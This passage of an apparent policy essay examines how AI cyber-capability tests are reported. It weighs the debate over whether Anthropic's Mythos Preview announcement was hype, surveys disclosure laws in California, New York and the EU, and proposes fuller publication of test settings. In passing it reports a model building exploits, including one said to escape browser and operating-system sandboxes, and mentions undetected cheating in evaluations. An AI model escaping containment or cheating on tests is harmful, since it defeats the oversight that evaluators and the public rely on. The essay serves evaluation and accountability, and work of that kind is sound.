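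Waiting for a patch justifies withholding a flaw, its exploit and often the name of the product, but not the number of runs or tokens. In September, while OpenAI was still reporting two zero-days that Astra had used in a test, it announced that Astra had used far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test.

### Contracts, national security and commercial interest

A confidentiality agreement between a developer and a tester can cover anything, including the score. Whether this secrecy is justified depends on what it protects. It may give maintainers time to fix a flaw or let a developer hide a disappointing result.

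Outsiders often can't tell why details are missing. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, tested the model on its own set of web attacks. Anthropic quoted XBOW's verdict that the model was a "significant step up over all existing models". Epoch AI had to read XBOW's scores off a chart for its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and could not confirm any further details, so the public lacked the information needed to judge the verdict.

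National security can sometimes justify withholding even a score. A foreign intelligence service could use precise results to decide which model is worth stealing, and a government's choice of tasks could reveal which attacks it fears. In the US government's voluntary tests, these reasons could justify withholding the challenges and perhaps the threshold, but hardly the basic procedure.

Governments also choose to publish some results. AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 behind the leading closed American models. There was less to protect because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but the assessment shows that government testers can publish a comparison without publishing the tasks.

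A company could cite commercial interest to withhold almost anything. The argument is strongest for a scaffold or private test that took months to build, because a competitor could copy it. Knowing the token budget is much less useful to a competitor, who can buy access to most models and measure how performance changes with the budget.

Testers may often omit settings because nobody requires them, rather than to keep them secret. Most published sources in the survey of benchmarks outside cybersecurity also gave no token limit, although misuse was hardly a concern there. If the lack of a requirement is the reason, a common reporting standard would help more than an argument about secrecy.

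### Was the alarm about Mythos Preview publicity?

Critics also accuse companies of publicising alarming results to make their models look powerful. Anthropic faced this accusation when it described Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme.

In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that he had not been able to try Mythos. He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected hype and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped it. Marcus also praised Anthropic's restraint. He argued that outsiders could not separate real danger from marketing, and that governments should therefore oversee releases.

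Marcus was more critical in a second post, *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement… was overblown*, in which he wrote, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He objected that Anthropic had made the task easier by turning off sandboxing, a protection that contains an attack. He also argued that open-weight models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models.

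*Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (Security Point Break, 2026) quotes Schneier, a security technologist, as calling the announcement of Mythos Preview "very much a PR play by Anthropic". But Schneier also thought that AI systems in general were already extremely good at finding and exploiting flaws. He said in an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly "Marketing Hype"*, that many smaller models were just as capable. He therefore objected mainly to treating Mythos Preview as exceptional.

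In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport noted that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. He considered this solid but incremental progress. The improvement looks more impressive in terms of the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

The ability to develop exploits was a primary motivation for Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). In an experiment with known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

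Marcus's objection about sandboxing is a good reason not to treat those 181 successes as 181 ways to take over someone's computer. But it doesn't explain the difference between the two models, because neither had to escape the sandbox. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview built an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's, but outsiders could not check this at the time.

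In AISI's testing, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, which gave Anthropic's claim of a real advance support from outside the company. But Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that AISI "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The results therefore supported concern about weakly defended networks more than general panic.

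By June there was enough evidence for a better comparison. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Epoch AI traced part of the dispute to a missing detail about checkpoints. An early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, but the version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger. People who used the same name for both versions could disagree even if both sides read their evidence correctly. Labeling the versions clearly would have prevented some of the confusion without helping an attacker.

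The evidence on finding new flaws is less conclusive. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Some of this increase may have come from more searching rather than a better model, since Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. The software library curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl and reported four false ones. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, but that Mythos Preview was better at judging their severity and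 made fewer false reports.

Marcus and Schneier were right that outsiders had to take too much on trust in April. Anthropic benefited from the attention and could have left more of the announcement to AISI and its partners. But a commercial motive doesn't make a result false, and Anthropic gave up sales by restricting the model. Later evidence supports its claim about exploitation, but its claim about discovery remains uncertain.

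### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have laws on what developers of advanced models must disclose, but none explicitly requires them to publish the number of runs or the token budget.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this.

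The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Its clause on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers may therefore not have to disclose tests of how much a model helps a human hacker.

A developer can redact information to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of information redacted and the reason, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule probably doesn't help when a summary omits the token budget. Since the law requires only a summary, a developer that never included the budget hasn't necessarily redacted anything and may not have to explain the omission.

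SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In principle, this could apply to exaggeration as well as false reassurance. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would be hard to use against a company that sincerely overestimated its model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments made after the legislature passed it brought it close to California's law, so it requires developers to publish frameworks and summaries but not full test records.

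The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stricter rule on records, which would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. Developers would not have had to publish these records under the rule, but replicability is a good standard for deciding which settings matter. The token budget, for example, matters because nobody can replicate a hacking test without knowing it.

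The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. For models with systemic risk, the documentation must include a detailed description of the evaluation methods, criteria and metrics. The AI Office can therefore get much more information than the public, and it must protect what is confidential.

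The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each model. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary needs to give only a high-level description of the risk assessment results.

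The European approach is better for oversight than for public understanding. Officials who see the full record can catch a misleading summary, but researchers and defenders still have to work from the summary.

### How testers could publish more

The easiest improvement is to publish aggregate scores with the full test settings. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI listed the number of tasks, the attempts per task and the token limit in a single caption. Irregular reported that the average success rate on its long attack scenarios rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra, without revealing how to complete any of them.

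Testers should also publish the numbers behind their charts. Epoch AI had to estimate many of AISI's scores from plots. It had to leave the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's Cooling Tower results out of its index because AISI had reported how many attempts succeeded but not the average number of steps. A table would have solved both problems. It could also give results for each task under a neutral label, such as "Task 17".

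A tester could let outsiders inspect its tasks by releasing them once they are retired. If it also published a hash of the whole suite at the start, anyone could later check that it had not replaced any tasks. This would work for suites like OpenAI's retired CTF challenges.

It would work less well for AISI, which still uses its older tasks to measure trends and would risk contaminating them. Some attack methods may also remain dangerous after a suite is saturated. In such cases, a tester could release a sample of the safer tasks, chosen at random because a tester would prefer to show its best work.

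Vetted researchers could examine material that is too sensitive to publish. Even a private answer can change how a score is interpreted. For example, ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the vulnerabilities it tests could be exploited with the standard protections off. Mythos Preview was credited with solving 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17.5%, but if 65% of the tasks are possible, it solved about 27% of those.

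Researchers with access to the tasks and transcripts could find faulty challenges and undetected cheating, which they can't do from a score alone. But if the developer chooses the researchers, it may exclude its critics. An independent body should choose them, and the developer should be able to remove dangerous details from their findings but not unfavourable conclusions.

A technical report by the evaluator is the most useful option for most readers. In its Zero Energy report, AISI disclosed the settings, the costs and its own mistake with the router. According to Help Net Security, AISI names the fields the models drew on, including protocol analysis and cryptography. This shows readers what kind of work the models did without giving them a method to copy.

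AISI also explains, in a passage that Mathur quotes, that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team. A developer could include the same caveats in a system card, but readers have more reason to trust them from a tester that isn't selling the model. Striking results help to justify AISI's budget, though, so it isn't entirely disinterested and needs to publish its settings as well.

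The main weakness of evaluators' reports is that they may come out only after the release, as AISI's report on the Astra models did. Before testing, a developer could agree to let the evaluator publish within 30 days of release, leaving out only unpatched flaws and dangerous methods. Readers would then know to ask why if no report appeared by the deadline.
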